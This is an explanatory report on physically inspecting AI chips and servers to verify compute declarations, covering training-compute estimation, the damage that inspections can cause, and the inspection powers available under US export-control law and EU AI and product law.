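# Physical inspection of AI chips and servers, and the limits on damaging them

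## What an inspection of AI hardware has to establish

In a physical inspection of artificial intelligence (AI) hardware, an inspector examines the computer chips that companies and states use to train and run AI models. The inspector may be a regulator's official, an accredited auditor or a member of a treaty body's staff. The company or state that runs the hardware, called the operator, normally first declares what chips it has, where they are and what they run. The inspector then checks whether this declaration is true.

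Chips attract this attention because they are hard to hide. Anyone can copy data and code, but a large training run needs buildings, a great deal of electricity and equipment that only a few companies make. This point is central to the case for verification in the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. Governments already base rules on hardware. The United States restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips, and the European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers supply the figures used to apply that threshold, and Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that none of the EU, the US and the UK had set up an independent technical way to check them.

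### Chips, servers, racks and clusters

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running AI models, and most are graphics processing units (GPUs). Several chips usually share a server, an enclosure with its own general-purpose processors (CPUs), memory, drives and network cards. Servers slide into a cabinet called a rack, and a cluster is a set of racks connected by a fast network so they can all work on the same job.

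The GB300 NVL72, a rack designed by the chip company Nvidia, shows how these pieces fit together. Nvidia says it contains 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Lenovo, which sells a version of the rack, lists 18 compute trays with four GPUs and two CPUs each, and nine switch trays that carry data between the GPUs. Each compute tray is a server, 44 millimetres high and weighing 29 kilograms. The rack draws about 135 kilowatts, and liquid carries away roughly 90% of the heat, so every tray has coolant connections as well as power and data connections. Ten thousand of these GPUs would fill 139 racks.

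An inspector who walks past such a rack sees the front of each tray, with its labels and cables, but no AI chips. The GPUs are inside the closed trays, under cold plates, which are metal blocks that coolant runs through.

### Five questions

An inspection may have to answer any of these:

- How many chips are there?
- Which chips are they? The model determines how fast a chip is and which export rules apply to it, and the serial number ties it to a particular sale or declaration.
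- Are they genuine and unaltered?
- Who uses them? The owner of the chips, the owner of the building and the customer who rents the computing time can be three different companies.
- What have they computed?

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) treats a chip's location, user and use as separate things to verify, since a chip can be in the right building and still serve a prohibited customer. For treaty inspections, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists chip identifiers, approved chip models, the site's total computing speed, activity logs, training records and signs of tampering.

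Even an accurate count requires checking that the hardware is genuine. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment alleging that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme used non-working replicas of servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for machines that had already left. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection. An inspector who only counted boxes and read stickers could have found the declared number. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend testing that the equipment works, examining the labels for tampering and checking the credentials of the company's representatives.

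### From a count of chips to training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation. The European Commission (2025) gives a formula for it in its guidelines to developers under the AI Act:

C = N × H × U × L

N is the number of chips and H is the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second. U is utilisation, the share of that peak the chips achieve in practice, and L is the length of the run in seconds.

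A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP is ten times the EU threshold. If each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about that of Nvidia's older H100, and utilisation is 40%, then 10,000 chips perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and need 25 million seconds, or about 289 days, to finish the run. With 100,000 chips it takes about 29 days. The first model that Epoch AI, a research group, estimates to have passed 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3 in February 2025, and the group projects around 30 such models by the start of 2027.

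The result is sensitive to numbers that don't appear on any label, such as utilisation. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the group's methods, puts typical utilisation in large distributed runs at about 30–50%. The 10,000-chip run would take 231 days at 50% utilisation and 386 days at 30%. The European Commission asks for estimates accurate to within 30%, and an inspector who assumed 40% utilisation without knowing the real figure could use up most of that margin with that assumption alone.

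Peak speed also depends on the number format, since chips calculate faster with shorter, less precise numbers, and on whether the manufacturer assumes the chip can skip some of the zeros in a calculation. Nvidia advertises 720 petaFLOP per second for a GB300 rack in an 8-bit format (a petaFLOP is 10¹⁵ FLOP). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's newest top-tier AI supercomputers deployed for the first time* gives 360 for training in the same format, or about 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for each chip. At that lower speed, 10,000 of these chips would finish the example run in about 58 days, but they would appear to need only 29 if an inspector used the advertised figure.

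### What a count can rule out

A chip count is most useful for setting an upper limit on how much computation a site could have done. No chip can exceed its peak speed, so an inspector can calculate this limit by assuming 100% utilisation. A site with 1,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, can perform at most about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in a year. If the count is complete and the chips stayed the same all year, the inspector can conclude that nobody completed a run of 10²⁶ operations there in that time, without relying on what the operator says about its software.

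At a site with 100,000 chips, the chip count gives inspectors very little evidence of whether the operator trained a model past the threshold. The operator could have done so in a month, or could have spent the month answering customers' queries. Some chip-hours spent on developing a model also don't count towards the legal total. Under the Commission's guidelines, developers must include the computation that generates non-public synthetic training data, even for samples they later discard, but may leave out safety evaluations and failed experiments. To tell these uses apart, inspectors need evidence of what the chips were computing.

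A count also covers only the places that inspectors visit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI had located the facilities holding 15% of an estimated 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, so a more thorough search would find more. Still, it could not trace about 4.5 million of the chips to a named owner. Satellites reliably detect data centres above roughly 10 megawatts, which the paper equates to about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

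The 10,000-chip cluster in the example is therefore at the edge of what satellites can find, and newer chips make the problem worse. Ten megawatts would power about 74 GB300 racks, not counting cooling and other overheads. Running in the 8-bit format at 40% utilisation, those racks could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in under four months. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) raises the further possibility that a violator could do forbidden research on a small secret cluster, then use the results in a large training run at a site that inspectors already monitor.

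### The proposal to inspect chips for evidence of training

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) gave the first detailed design for inspecting chips to verify compliance with rules on training, and not just to locate them. (Chinchilla was a language model from 2022.) Shavit compared the problem to uranium enrichment, where the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, so finding the machines does not reveal their purpose.

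Under this design, software built into each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model being trained. The developer would keep records of every training run, and inspectors would check that those records could have produced the fingerprints. Governments would track chips from the factory so that nobody could build up an undeclared stock. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, confirming each chip's serial number, reading its log and looking for signs of tampering.

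Physical inspection matters because an owner with unlimited time alone with a chip can defeat its electronic defences. Shavit argued that most such attacks leave physical damage that is very hard to conceal. Inspectors would not need to see every chip, since catching one chip from a forbidden training run is enough. For runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP and a world stock of 10 million chips, Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors would be enough. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 in 2021.

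The estimate's weak point is its assumption that the chips keep the logs. Shavit acknowledged that manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features. In 2026, Ansari still rated hardware that meters a chip's computation as needing research and development. For now, inspectors have to rely mainly on the operator's records and on measurements from outside the chip to learn what a cluster computed.

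### Degrees of intrusion and kinds of damage

Inspectors can learn some things without touching the equipment and others only by taking it apart. Damage to the operator includes broken hardware, idle chips, a lost warranty and secrets revealed to outsiders. The damage depends on the machine and on how carefully people work, but for a rack like the GB300 it is roughly as follows.

| Step | Hardware | Computing time | Warranty | Secrecy |
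|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading records | No risk | None | No effect | Customers, purchases, capacity |
| Looking at racks and labels | Almost no risk | None | No effect | Site layout, scale, suppliers |
| Clamping on a sensor | Low risk | None, or a short stop for fitting | Usually no effect if it stays outside the chassis | Patterns in power or network use that hint at the workload |
| Opening a chassis | Static, coolant leaks, bent connectors | At least four GPUs out of service | Depends on the manufacturer's terms | Internal configuration; access to drives |
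| Powering down | Some parts may fail on restart | Every chip affected, plus restart time | Normally no effect | Little by itself |
| Removing a chip | Serious risk to the chip and its board | The tray stays out until repair | At risk without the manufacturer's consent | The chip may leave the operator's control |
| Destroying a chip | Total loss | Lost until a replacement arrives | Lost for that chip | The chip's design and any stored keys |

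Some of these steps cannot be done in isolation. A GB300 tray takes its power and coolant through connectors at the back, so pulling it out far enough to lift the lid also shuts it down. Each board in the tray carries one CPU and two GPUs, so trying to remove one GPU also risks damaging the other GPU and the CPU.

Opening a tray is otherwise part of routine service. Technicians can remove the cover without tools to reach parts such as drives and network adapters, and Lenovo states that they can service trays without draining the coolant. Leaks remain a danger. NVIDIA's *Hardware*, a guide to the preceding GB200 rack, gives equipment damage and downtime as reasons for the rack's leak detectors. Detaching a GPU goes well beyond routine service, and an operator with a three-year warranty would want the manufacturer's written agreement first.

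Lost computing time can easily cost more than the hardware. The chips in a large training run work in sync, and Shavit noted that pausing one can leave all the others waiting. If 100,000 chips in the earlier example stand idle for an hour, the operator loses about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly half of what it took to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Inspectors can avoid much of this loss by choosing trays that are idle or already due for maintenance. The operator can also replace a tray they take away with a spare. Lenovo recommends keeping spare trays equal to 2% of an order for customers who need next-day repairs.

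Secrets, unlike hardware, cannot be replaced. A GB300 tray has room for eight data drives, according to NVIDIA's *Appendix B*, and these could hold customers' files or parts of a model. Shavit suggested removing the storage before sending a chip to a neutral site for inspection, which would also keep inspectors out of the data centre.

The right degree of intrusion depends on the question an inspection has to answer, and more intrusive methods do not always reveal more. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspection as invasive and highly effective, and checks of export documents as non-invasive but weak. They also give a high rating to a non-invasive method that estimates a chip's location from how quickly it responds to trusted servers, though this method gives no information about what the chip is computing.

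### Four settings

The question an inspection has to answer depends on its purpose. In export enforcement, officials mostly need to know whether particular chips are still where the exporter said they would be, and who has them. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers controls on exports with both civilian and military uses, does this work. A serial number on a working machine may be all the evidence its officials need.

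Domestic AI regulation is more concerned with what the chips computed, such as whether a model crossed a compute threshold. The regulator has the advantage that it can require companies to keep records and penalise those that don't. Its right to enter a building comes from statute, as it does for export officials in their own country.

A private auditor has no such power and needs the operator's agreement. The contract can settle in advance what the auditor may open and who pays for a broken tray, but the operator can refuse to sign unless a regulator or a customer makes the audit a condition of doing business. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that accredited auditors could help BIS, which has few staff for the number of chips in circulation, but no system for accrediting them exists yet.

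Under a treaty, the operator may be a government with the skill to alter chips and a military reason to keep inspectors away from them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) aims for verification that protects company secrets, state secrets and personal data. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even a site's location or computing capacity could reveal other strategic information. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends building AI data centres apart from military installations, so that inspectors can watch the data centres closely without seeing the installations. Ansari found that the hardware mechanisms most needed for verifying treaties are also the least mature.

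## Getting authority to inspect under export-control law

In the United States, the broadest powers to physically examine AI chips come from export-control law. This law regulates the chip itself, so officials can ask to see, test or hold it without having to prove anything about the models it runs. Congress set out these powers in 2018 in 50 U.S.C. 4820, *Enforcement*, and gave them to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department includes BIS.

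### What officials may inspect, and where

Section 4820(a) allows officials to:

- inspect, search, detain and seize items that are subject to export controls, and search any vehicle, ship or aircraft they believe is carrying illegal exports
- carry out inspections before granting a licence, and post-shipment verifications, which are visits to check that exported goods are where, and with whom, the exporter said they would be
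- demand books and records, and subpoena people to testify
- investigate inside and outside the United States, "consistent with applicable law"

A court can order a company that ignores a subpoena to comply, and can punish it for contempt if it still refuses. BIS must keep the information it obtains confidential unless the Secretary decides that releasing it is in the national interest. This partly protects operators' secrets, though congressional committees can request the information. Operators have less protection in court because section 4821, with narrow exceptions, exempts export-control decisions from the judicial-review chapter of the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing a federal agency.

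The statute mentions items and conveyances but not buildings. However, a regulation, 15 CFR 758.7, as published by the Bureau of Industry and Security, allows officials to inspect at any location inside or outside the United States. Its examples are borders, ports, freight forwarders' premises, bonded warehouses, foreign trade zones, and manufacturing, transport and storage facilities. Data centres are not listed, but the list is open-ended.

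The regulation covers items that someone has exported, is exporting or is about to export. It also covers re-exports, which go from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, which are changes of user or use within a foreign country. It clearly covers a server on a California loading dock addressed to Singapore, and one already in Singapore. It does not seem to cover a server that an American company bought for its own data centre in Texas and never planned to ship abroad. The statute is broader and covers any item "subject to controls", but a regulator who wants to know what a domestic cluster has computed would have a stronger legal basis under a different law.

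An inspection under the regulation can include identifying the item, conducting a "technical appraisal" of it, and checking its value and quantity against the exporter's filing. The regulation's only explanation of "technical appraisal" is the word "analysis" in brackets. For an AI chip, the term could reasonably cover reading the serial number, switching the chip on and measuring its speed. It is unclear whether it also covers opening a chassis or detaching a chip.

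All these powers are subject to the US Constitution, including the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches. The regulation gives four examples of when courts do not require a warrant: consent, an emergency, a lawful arrest and a search at the border. An official opening a crate at a port can probably rely on the border exception. At a warehouse far from any border, the official would need a warrant, the owner's consent or another exception.

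### Taking a sample

An official who decides that an item "cannot be properly identified" may take a sample for closer examination or laboratory analysis. The sample must be the minimum representative amount needed.

This rule follows the procedure for sampling imported goods, and it suits materials better than machines. Under the regulation, officials are to consider whether the material is solid, liquid or gas, and the size and shape of its container. A laboratory can test a few millilitres from a drum of solvent, but the smallest useful sample of an AI chip is a whole chip. In a rack like the GB300, where two GPUs and a CPU share a board, it may be the whole board. The rule therefore limits how many chips officials can take from a shipment, but not what the laboratory does to them.

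Officials must notify the exporter and the final recipient by letter when they take a sample. The letter records the place and date, the licence and invoice numbers, the quantity, a description and the manufacturer's number. Officials put a copy in the opened container. The regulation doesn't require them to give advance notice, use a test that leaves the chip working, or pay for a chip that the test ruins. They dispose of samples under customs procedures.

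Seizure has a higher threshold. Officials need probable cause to believe that the government could take ownership of the property through a legal process called forfeiture. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025, the agency carried out 705 detentions and 232 seizures across all types of goods. Detention can harm the owner even if it doesn't damage the chips, because they can't be used while they are in a customs warehouse.

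### Testing H200-class chips before export

In January 2026, BIS made laboratory testing a condition for some chip exports to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) applies to chips such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. Before the rule, BIS presumed that it would deny licences to send them to China or Macau. It now reviews applications case by case if the chip falls below two thresholds:

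- total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000
- total memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip exchanges data with its memory, below 6,500 gigabytes per second

TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. A chip that runs twice as fast on numbers half as long gets the same score at both lengths, which removes much of the ambiguity about number formats. An H200 scores about 16,000.

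An independent laboratory must review every shipment before it leaves the United States, but it doesn't have to test every chip. BIS explains in the introduction to the rule that the laboratory can test a representative sample of a batch, and that the laboratory chooses the sample, so an exporter can't submit a few chips it has prepared for the test. BIS did not set a sample size.

The laboratory has to confirm that four figures are no higher than those in the licence application: TPP, memory bandwidth, the capacity of the memory packaged with the chip, and interconnect bandwidth, which is how fast the chip exchanges data with other hardware. The applicant must also declare the chip's peak power consumption, but the laboratory doesn't have to confirm it. Technicians can measure speed and bandwidth on a working chip, so the test need not cause damage. However, the test measures the chip as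 configured on the day, so if firmware were holding back a faster chip, a simple speed test would record the lower speed.

To qualify, a laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and do the testing there. It can't be controlled by a company based in Macau or in Country Group D:5, a BIS list of 22 countries that includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It also can't own a stake in any party to the sale, or gain anything from the export beyond its testing fee. The exporter passes the laboratory's certificate to BIS, which can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason.

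Testing chips in the United States requires no foreign government's permission, but it doesn't show where the chips go next. BIS relies on the applicant's paperwork to learn that. The applicant must describe the buyer's physical security and how the buyer checks its own customers, and list any remote users in China and seven other countries. The applicant must also show that the chips it sends to China and Macau will have no more than half the total TPP of those it has shipped to US customers. The rule does not require the buyer to accept visits from US officials, although BIS plans to confirm the applicant's statements by "any methods it deems appropriate".

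### Why the powers weaken abroad

The regulation nominally applies at any location outside the United States, but US officials have no general right to force their way into a warehouse in Malaysia or China. They need the host state's permission to work there and the operator's permission to enter.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) describes how post-shipment verifications work. Specialists look for high-risk shipments in shipping records, licence records and intelligence reports. An export control officer then visits the buyer to see whether the goods are there and being used as intended. BIS rates each check "favorable" if the buyer is following the rules, "unfavorable" if there are signs of a violation, and "unverified" if the officer couldn't finish the check, for instance because the buyer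 refused to cooperate or had disappeared.

If an operator turns an officer away, BIS is supposed to add the company to a watch list, so that its future licence applications get more scrutiny. BIS can also open an investigation or put the company on the Entity List, which restricts its access to US goods. Export Compliance Daily reported that evading US end-use checks was among the reasons for one batch of 26 additions to the Entity List. The threat of these measures matters most to a company that wants to keep buying American chips, and would do little to deter a front company set up to make one purchase.

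Host states can use their own laws to collect information that US officials cannot demand. In November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

### How many visits BIS makes

BIS completed 1,840 checks on controlled goods of every kind in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, all but 54 of them after shipment. Export control officers based at US embassies and consulates did about 88% of the checks. A House bill reproduced on Congress.wiki put the number of these officers abroad in 2025 at 11, with none assigned to dozens of countries. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) gave the number as 12 and reported a plan to increase it to 30.

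The 2025 total works out at about 135 checks for each of the 12 officers, or between two and three a week, often in different countries. That may leave enough time to confirm that a few crates arrived, but little time to switch on servers and compare serial numbers in a data centre with thousands of chips.

In fiscal year 2024, BIS selected 174 of about 1.79 million exports to China and Hong Kong for verification, or roughly one in 10,300. The chance of a check should be higher for suspicious shipments, since specialists target the riskiest ones, but the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General also found problems after selection. Of 642 verifications from fiscal years 2020 to 2024, 99 were still open in the BIS case system, including 23 that nobody had carried out. Officers had completed most of the other 76, but specialists had not rated the results and sent them to a supervisor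 for closure, and half had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases with unsatisfactory results, BIS had not put the Chinese parties on its watch list.

BIS managers learned of the backlog from the auditors. The case system can't alert staff to overdue checks, so supervisors have to look through the checks one by one. BIS agreed to improve its monitoring. Until it does, sending out more officers could add to the backlog of unread results.

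Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027 Impacting Export Controls Enforcement* reports that the agency has asked Congress for $450 million, up from $235 million in fiscal year 2026. The increase would pay for 290 more enforcement agents, 57 staff to develop leads and prosecute cases, 38 specialised engineers and 40 more export control officers abroad.

Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* suggests that the 1,077 positions in the request are the new total, while Mondaq reports that they are all additional. A total is more likely, because Congress's audit agency, GAO, counted 585 funded positions in fiscal year 2024, and the four groups of new staff would bring that to 1,010, close to the number requested.

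Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a House subcommittee in April 2026 that fines would cover the cost of the new agents, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). This argument supports hiring agents more than it supports inspection visits, because fines come mostly from companies that US authorities can reach, and a visit raises no money if every chip is in place.

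### Getting consent through a licence

BIS lacks authority abroad, but it can make access a condition of supply. The clearest example for AI hardware was the Data Center Validated End-User authorisation, which BIS introduced in October 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). A foreign data centre that passed a review could receive AI chips without a separate licence for each shipment. Data centres in D:5 countries, including China, could not apply.

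In return, the data centre had to accept on-site reviews by US officials. BIS could also write inspections into the approval letter, along with security requirements and limits on who could use the chips. The host government had to assure the United States that the technology would be used safely and securely. BIS therefore had the agreement of both parties that could otherwise block a visit, and it could suspend or revoke the approval if the operator changed its mind.

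The data centre also had to report twice a year on:

- its current inventory of the chips and other items it had received under the authorisation
- when they arrived and who received them
- how it was using its computing power
- its current customers and what each was using

During the on-site reviews, officials could check these reports by comparing the declared inventory with the racks, and the customer list with the operator's contracts and logs.

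In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule split the authorisation into universal and national versions, each with its own security conditions, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* explains. That May, under the Trump administration, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

### What the November 2026 rule changed

An interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026. It also removed the Data Center Validated End-User authorisation, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms. The inventory reports, the agreement to on-site reviews and the host government's assurances were part of that authorisation, so they ended too. The older, general Validated End-User programme remains.

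The new rule is mainly about renting chips. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre if they know that it gives, or will give, companies based in D:5 countries or Macau access to more than 12 million TPP, the combined performance of about 750 H100s or H200s. Suppliers must request and record information about the data centre's checks on its customers. If the data centre won't provide enough, BIS will presume the supplier knew about the prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt.

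A new licence requirement also covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Recipients with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the reports must include the product, quantity, date, destination and end users.

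These duties replace only part of what BIS lost. Neither the National Law Review article nor Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes a general duty for data centres to report their inventory or admit US officials.

| | Data Center Validated End-User | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Data centre reports its inventory twice a year | Supplier reports monthly shipments to US-owned recipients in five countries |
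| Customers | Data centre sends BIS a list | Supplier keeps records of the data centre's customer checks |
| Use of computing power | Data centre describes it to BIS | Supplier warns the recipient that some later uses need a licence |
| On-site review | Data centre agrees in advance | No general duty |
| Host government | Gives assurances | BIS considers cooperation when reviewing licences for the five countries |

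An inspector can compare a data centre's inventory with the machines on site, because the inventory lists what the data centre says it still has. A shipment report shows only what a supplier sent in a particular month.

The rule extends BIS's authority in another respect. A data centre that already has the chips may need a licence before it starts renting more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese company, because BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer. The transfer would also bring the chips under the inspection regulation, at least formally. Data centres that already provide this much access have 90 days from the rule's effective date to obtain a licence. BIS could require on-site reviews as a condition of those licences and so recover some of the access it gave up.

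BIS may not have the legal authority for all of this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise companies that its regulations did not cover providing computing power. The agency had also supported a bill that would give it power over remote access, but the bill has not become law. If a court rejected BIS's new position, any visits that BIS had made a condition of remote-access licences could also be challenged. Its authority over exports of the chips themselves is stronger.

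### The Chip Security Act

Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require covered chips to have a way of verifying their location before they are exported. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, the Senate version would give companies 180 days to comply. They would also have to tell the Commerce Department if someone diverted or tampered with a chip, or if one turned up somewhere other than the location on its licence.

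The Chip Security Act could increase the demand for physical inspections, depending on its final wording. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a draft substitute from July, lists several acceptable mechanisms. These include a location check that sends signals between the chip and a trusted server, "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the approved destination, and regular certification by a US-based company that it still controls and can account for all the chips. Under this draft, an exporter whose chips had no location software could send people to count them.

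The audits in the draft are a way for companies to comply. They do not give BIS a new right of entry, so the auditor would still need the operator's permission. The bill also would not require anything that could disable a chip. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a page supporting the bill, quotes a clause stating that the bill does not require kill switches or geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside a set area.

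The bill has not become law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended text 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, the last action recorded on FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* page. In July 2026, the Senate was expected to add the bill to its annual defence policy legislation, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article posted by Senator Banks's office.

### Accredited private auditors

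If BIS can't visit enough sites itself, it could require exporters to hire inspectors, such as the accredited auditors that Avellar and Grunewald suggest. For example, a licence could require a yearly audit that the exporter or the data centre pays for.

The main argument for using commercial auditors is capacity, since audit firms could hire engineers in the countries where the chips are and spend several days at each site. Some governments might also find a commercial auditor easier to accept than a US official. The January 2026 rule already relies on private laboratories for testing, so BIS has some experience setting qualifications and reserving the right to withdraw them.

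The main objection is that auditors would depend on the companies they audit. An exporter wants a clean report and can hire a different auditor next year, which rewards lenient auditors. The January rule prohibits laboratories from owning a stake in the sale, but the exporter still pays their fees.

This conflict of interest is more serious for site audits than for laboratory tests. If BIS doubts a laboratory's result, it can have another laboratory test more chips from the same batch before export. An audit abroad is harder to repeat because the operator can move servers in or out after the auditor leaves. An auditor with a reason not to look closely would also be easier to fool with replicas like those in the alleged Super Micro scheme.

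BIS could reduce the problem by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a common fund, so that a strict auditor would not lose clients. Auditors could send their findings to BIS and the client at the same time, and BIS officers could revisit a random share of the sites soon afterwards, though all of this would take staff time. Private auditors also can't issue subpoenas or seize chips, so a suspicious finding would achieve little unless BIS followed it up. The 99 open verifications in China and Hong Kong give little reason to expect that it would. The certifications in the draft Chip Security Act would be weaker evidence than an independent audit, because the company that controls the chips would be vouching for itself.

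## Getting authority to inspect under AI and product law

Export-control powers probably don't reach a cluster that an American company bought for its own use, so a regulator who wants to inspect one needs another source of authority. Laws on AI regulate models and finished products, and they rely mostly on documents. The clearest right to enter a building is in the EU's AI Act, but it covers certain AI products and doesn't mention chips.

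### Requests to model developers in the EU

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks, and for AI systems, which are products such as chatbots that use a model. The European Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. Its formal powers over providers of these models began on 2 August 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three escalating powers, starting with requests for documents.

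Article 91 of the Act covers these requests. The Commission can ask for the documentation that the Act requires providers to draw up, and for any other information it needs to assess compliance, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required and a deadline, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 91*. An official could therefore ask for the figures needed to calculate a run's training compute, but all of them would come from the provider.

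If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks, for instance after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the Commission to request access through APIs (connections that let one program use another) or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

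### Access to hosting infrastructure

The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026. A decision requesting access must specify the technical means, the components, the conditions and the time limit. It can also set a minimum speed for the connection, so a provider can't comply with one that is too slow to use. The access may include:

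- APIs and internal access
- source code and model weights, the numbers a model learns during training
- "the infrastructure used for hosting the general-purpose AI model"
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while interacting with the model

The Commission can ask for every level of access that the provider's employees have, and can require the provider to switch off logging of what the evaluators do. CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) shows that the draft published in March 2026 already included hosting infrastructure, so it remained after public consultation.

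The regulation doesn't specify whether this includes entering the building. The better reading is that it doesn't, because Article 92 authorises technical means and tools, and an implementing regulation can't create a power that the Act lacks. The regulation also doesn't mention court approval or police assistance, both of which EU legislators included in a right of entry they adopted the same month. The reference to employees could support the opposite reading, since some employees service the machines.

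The Commission probably gets a remote login. An expert with administrator rights on a server could list the chips its software detects, often with their models and serial numbers. That falls well short of an independent count, because the provider chooses which servers to connect and controls the software that reports on them. "Hosting" also usually means running a finished model, and the cluster that trained it may be in another country and belong to another company.

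Remote access has an advantage over a visit because the regulation doesn't limit it to infrastructure in the EU, whereas EU officials have no right to enter a data centre in Texas. Providers also have good reason to cooperate, because the Commission can fine those that withhold access. In urgent cases, it can also keep a model off the market if there appears to be an infringement and a risk of serious harm.

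### Who carries out the evaluation

The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It can choose them through an open call, directly from the scientific panel, or through the EU's procurement procedures. An open call may produce a standing list for later appointments. Each call has its own selection criteria, so the Commission could ask for hardware engineers.

Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources that the expert shares with a provider. It must also consider the expert's contracts with any provider, including the one under evaluation, over at least the previous 12 months. These checks may count against some of the people who know AI servers best, since they are likely to have worked for the companies that use them. Experts must declare their interests, keep secrets confidential and maintain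 security protocols. The provider can object to an expert if it gives reasons, and the Commission can end the appointment if serious doubts arise about the expert's independence.

### Physical checks under product law

EU product law gives officials much more direct powers. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019) governs market surveillance, the checks that national authorities make on whether goods comply with EU rules. Article 14 requires member states to give these authorities at least the power to:

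- carry out unannounced on-site inspections and physical checks of products
- enter any premises, land or vehicle that a business uses for its trade, to find violations and obtain evidence
- demand technical documents, supply-chain information and, where necessary, access to embedded software
- acquire samples, including under a cover identity, and reverse-engineer them

An authority can also require a business to destroy a non-compliant product or make it inoperable. It must use all these powers proportionately, and a member state may require court approval for their use.

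The sampling power suits AI chips better than its counterpart in US export regulations, which lets officials take samples from a shipment. An EU official could buy a server from a dealer and have a laboratory take it apart without stopping anyone's cluster. The laboratory could check whether a chip on sale matches its specifications, but it would learn nothing about the chips in a particular data centre.

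The regulation applies only to products covered by a list of EU laws. Servers generally fall under the rules on electrical safety and electromagnetic interference, so an authority could examine one for those purposes. But the authority's powers must relate to the purpose of the check, so it would be hard to justify using an electrical-safety visit to count GPUs for an AI regulator.

The right of entry also applies to "economic operators", mainly manufacturers, importers, distributors and their representatives. A data centre that bought its servers is normally an end user. The power is therefore better suited to inspecting a server factory or an importer's warehouse than the data centre where the chips are used.

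### Why a training cluster may fall outside

Article 74 of the AI Act extends these powers to AI, but it doesn't make a chip an AI system. Authorities must read "product" in the 2019 regulation as including AI systems, and "economic operator" as including everyone the AI Act covers (European Commission, *Article 74*). Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou (2025), in *Market surveillance and control of AI systems in the Union market*, explain that this rules out any argument about whether an AI system is a product.

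The Act defines an AI system as a "machine-based system" that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*). A chip on its own does arithmetic, and a training cluster produces a model, which the Act regulates separately.

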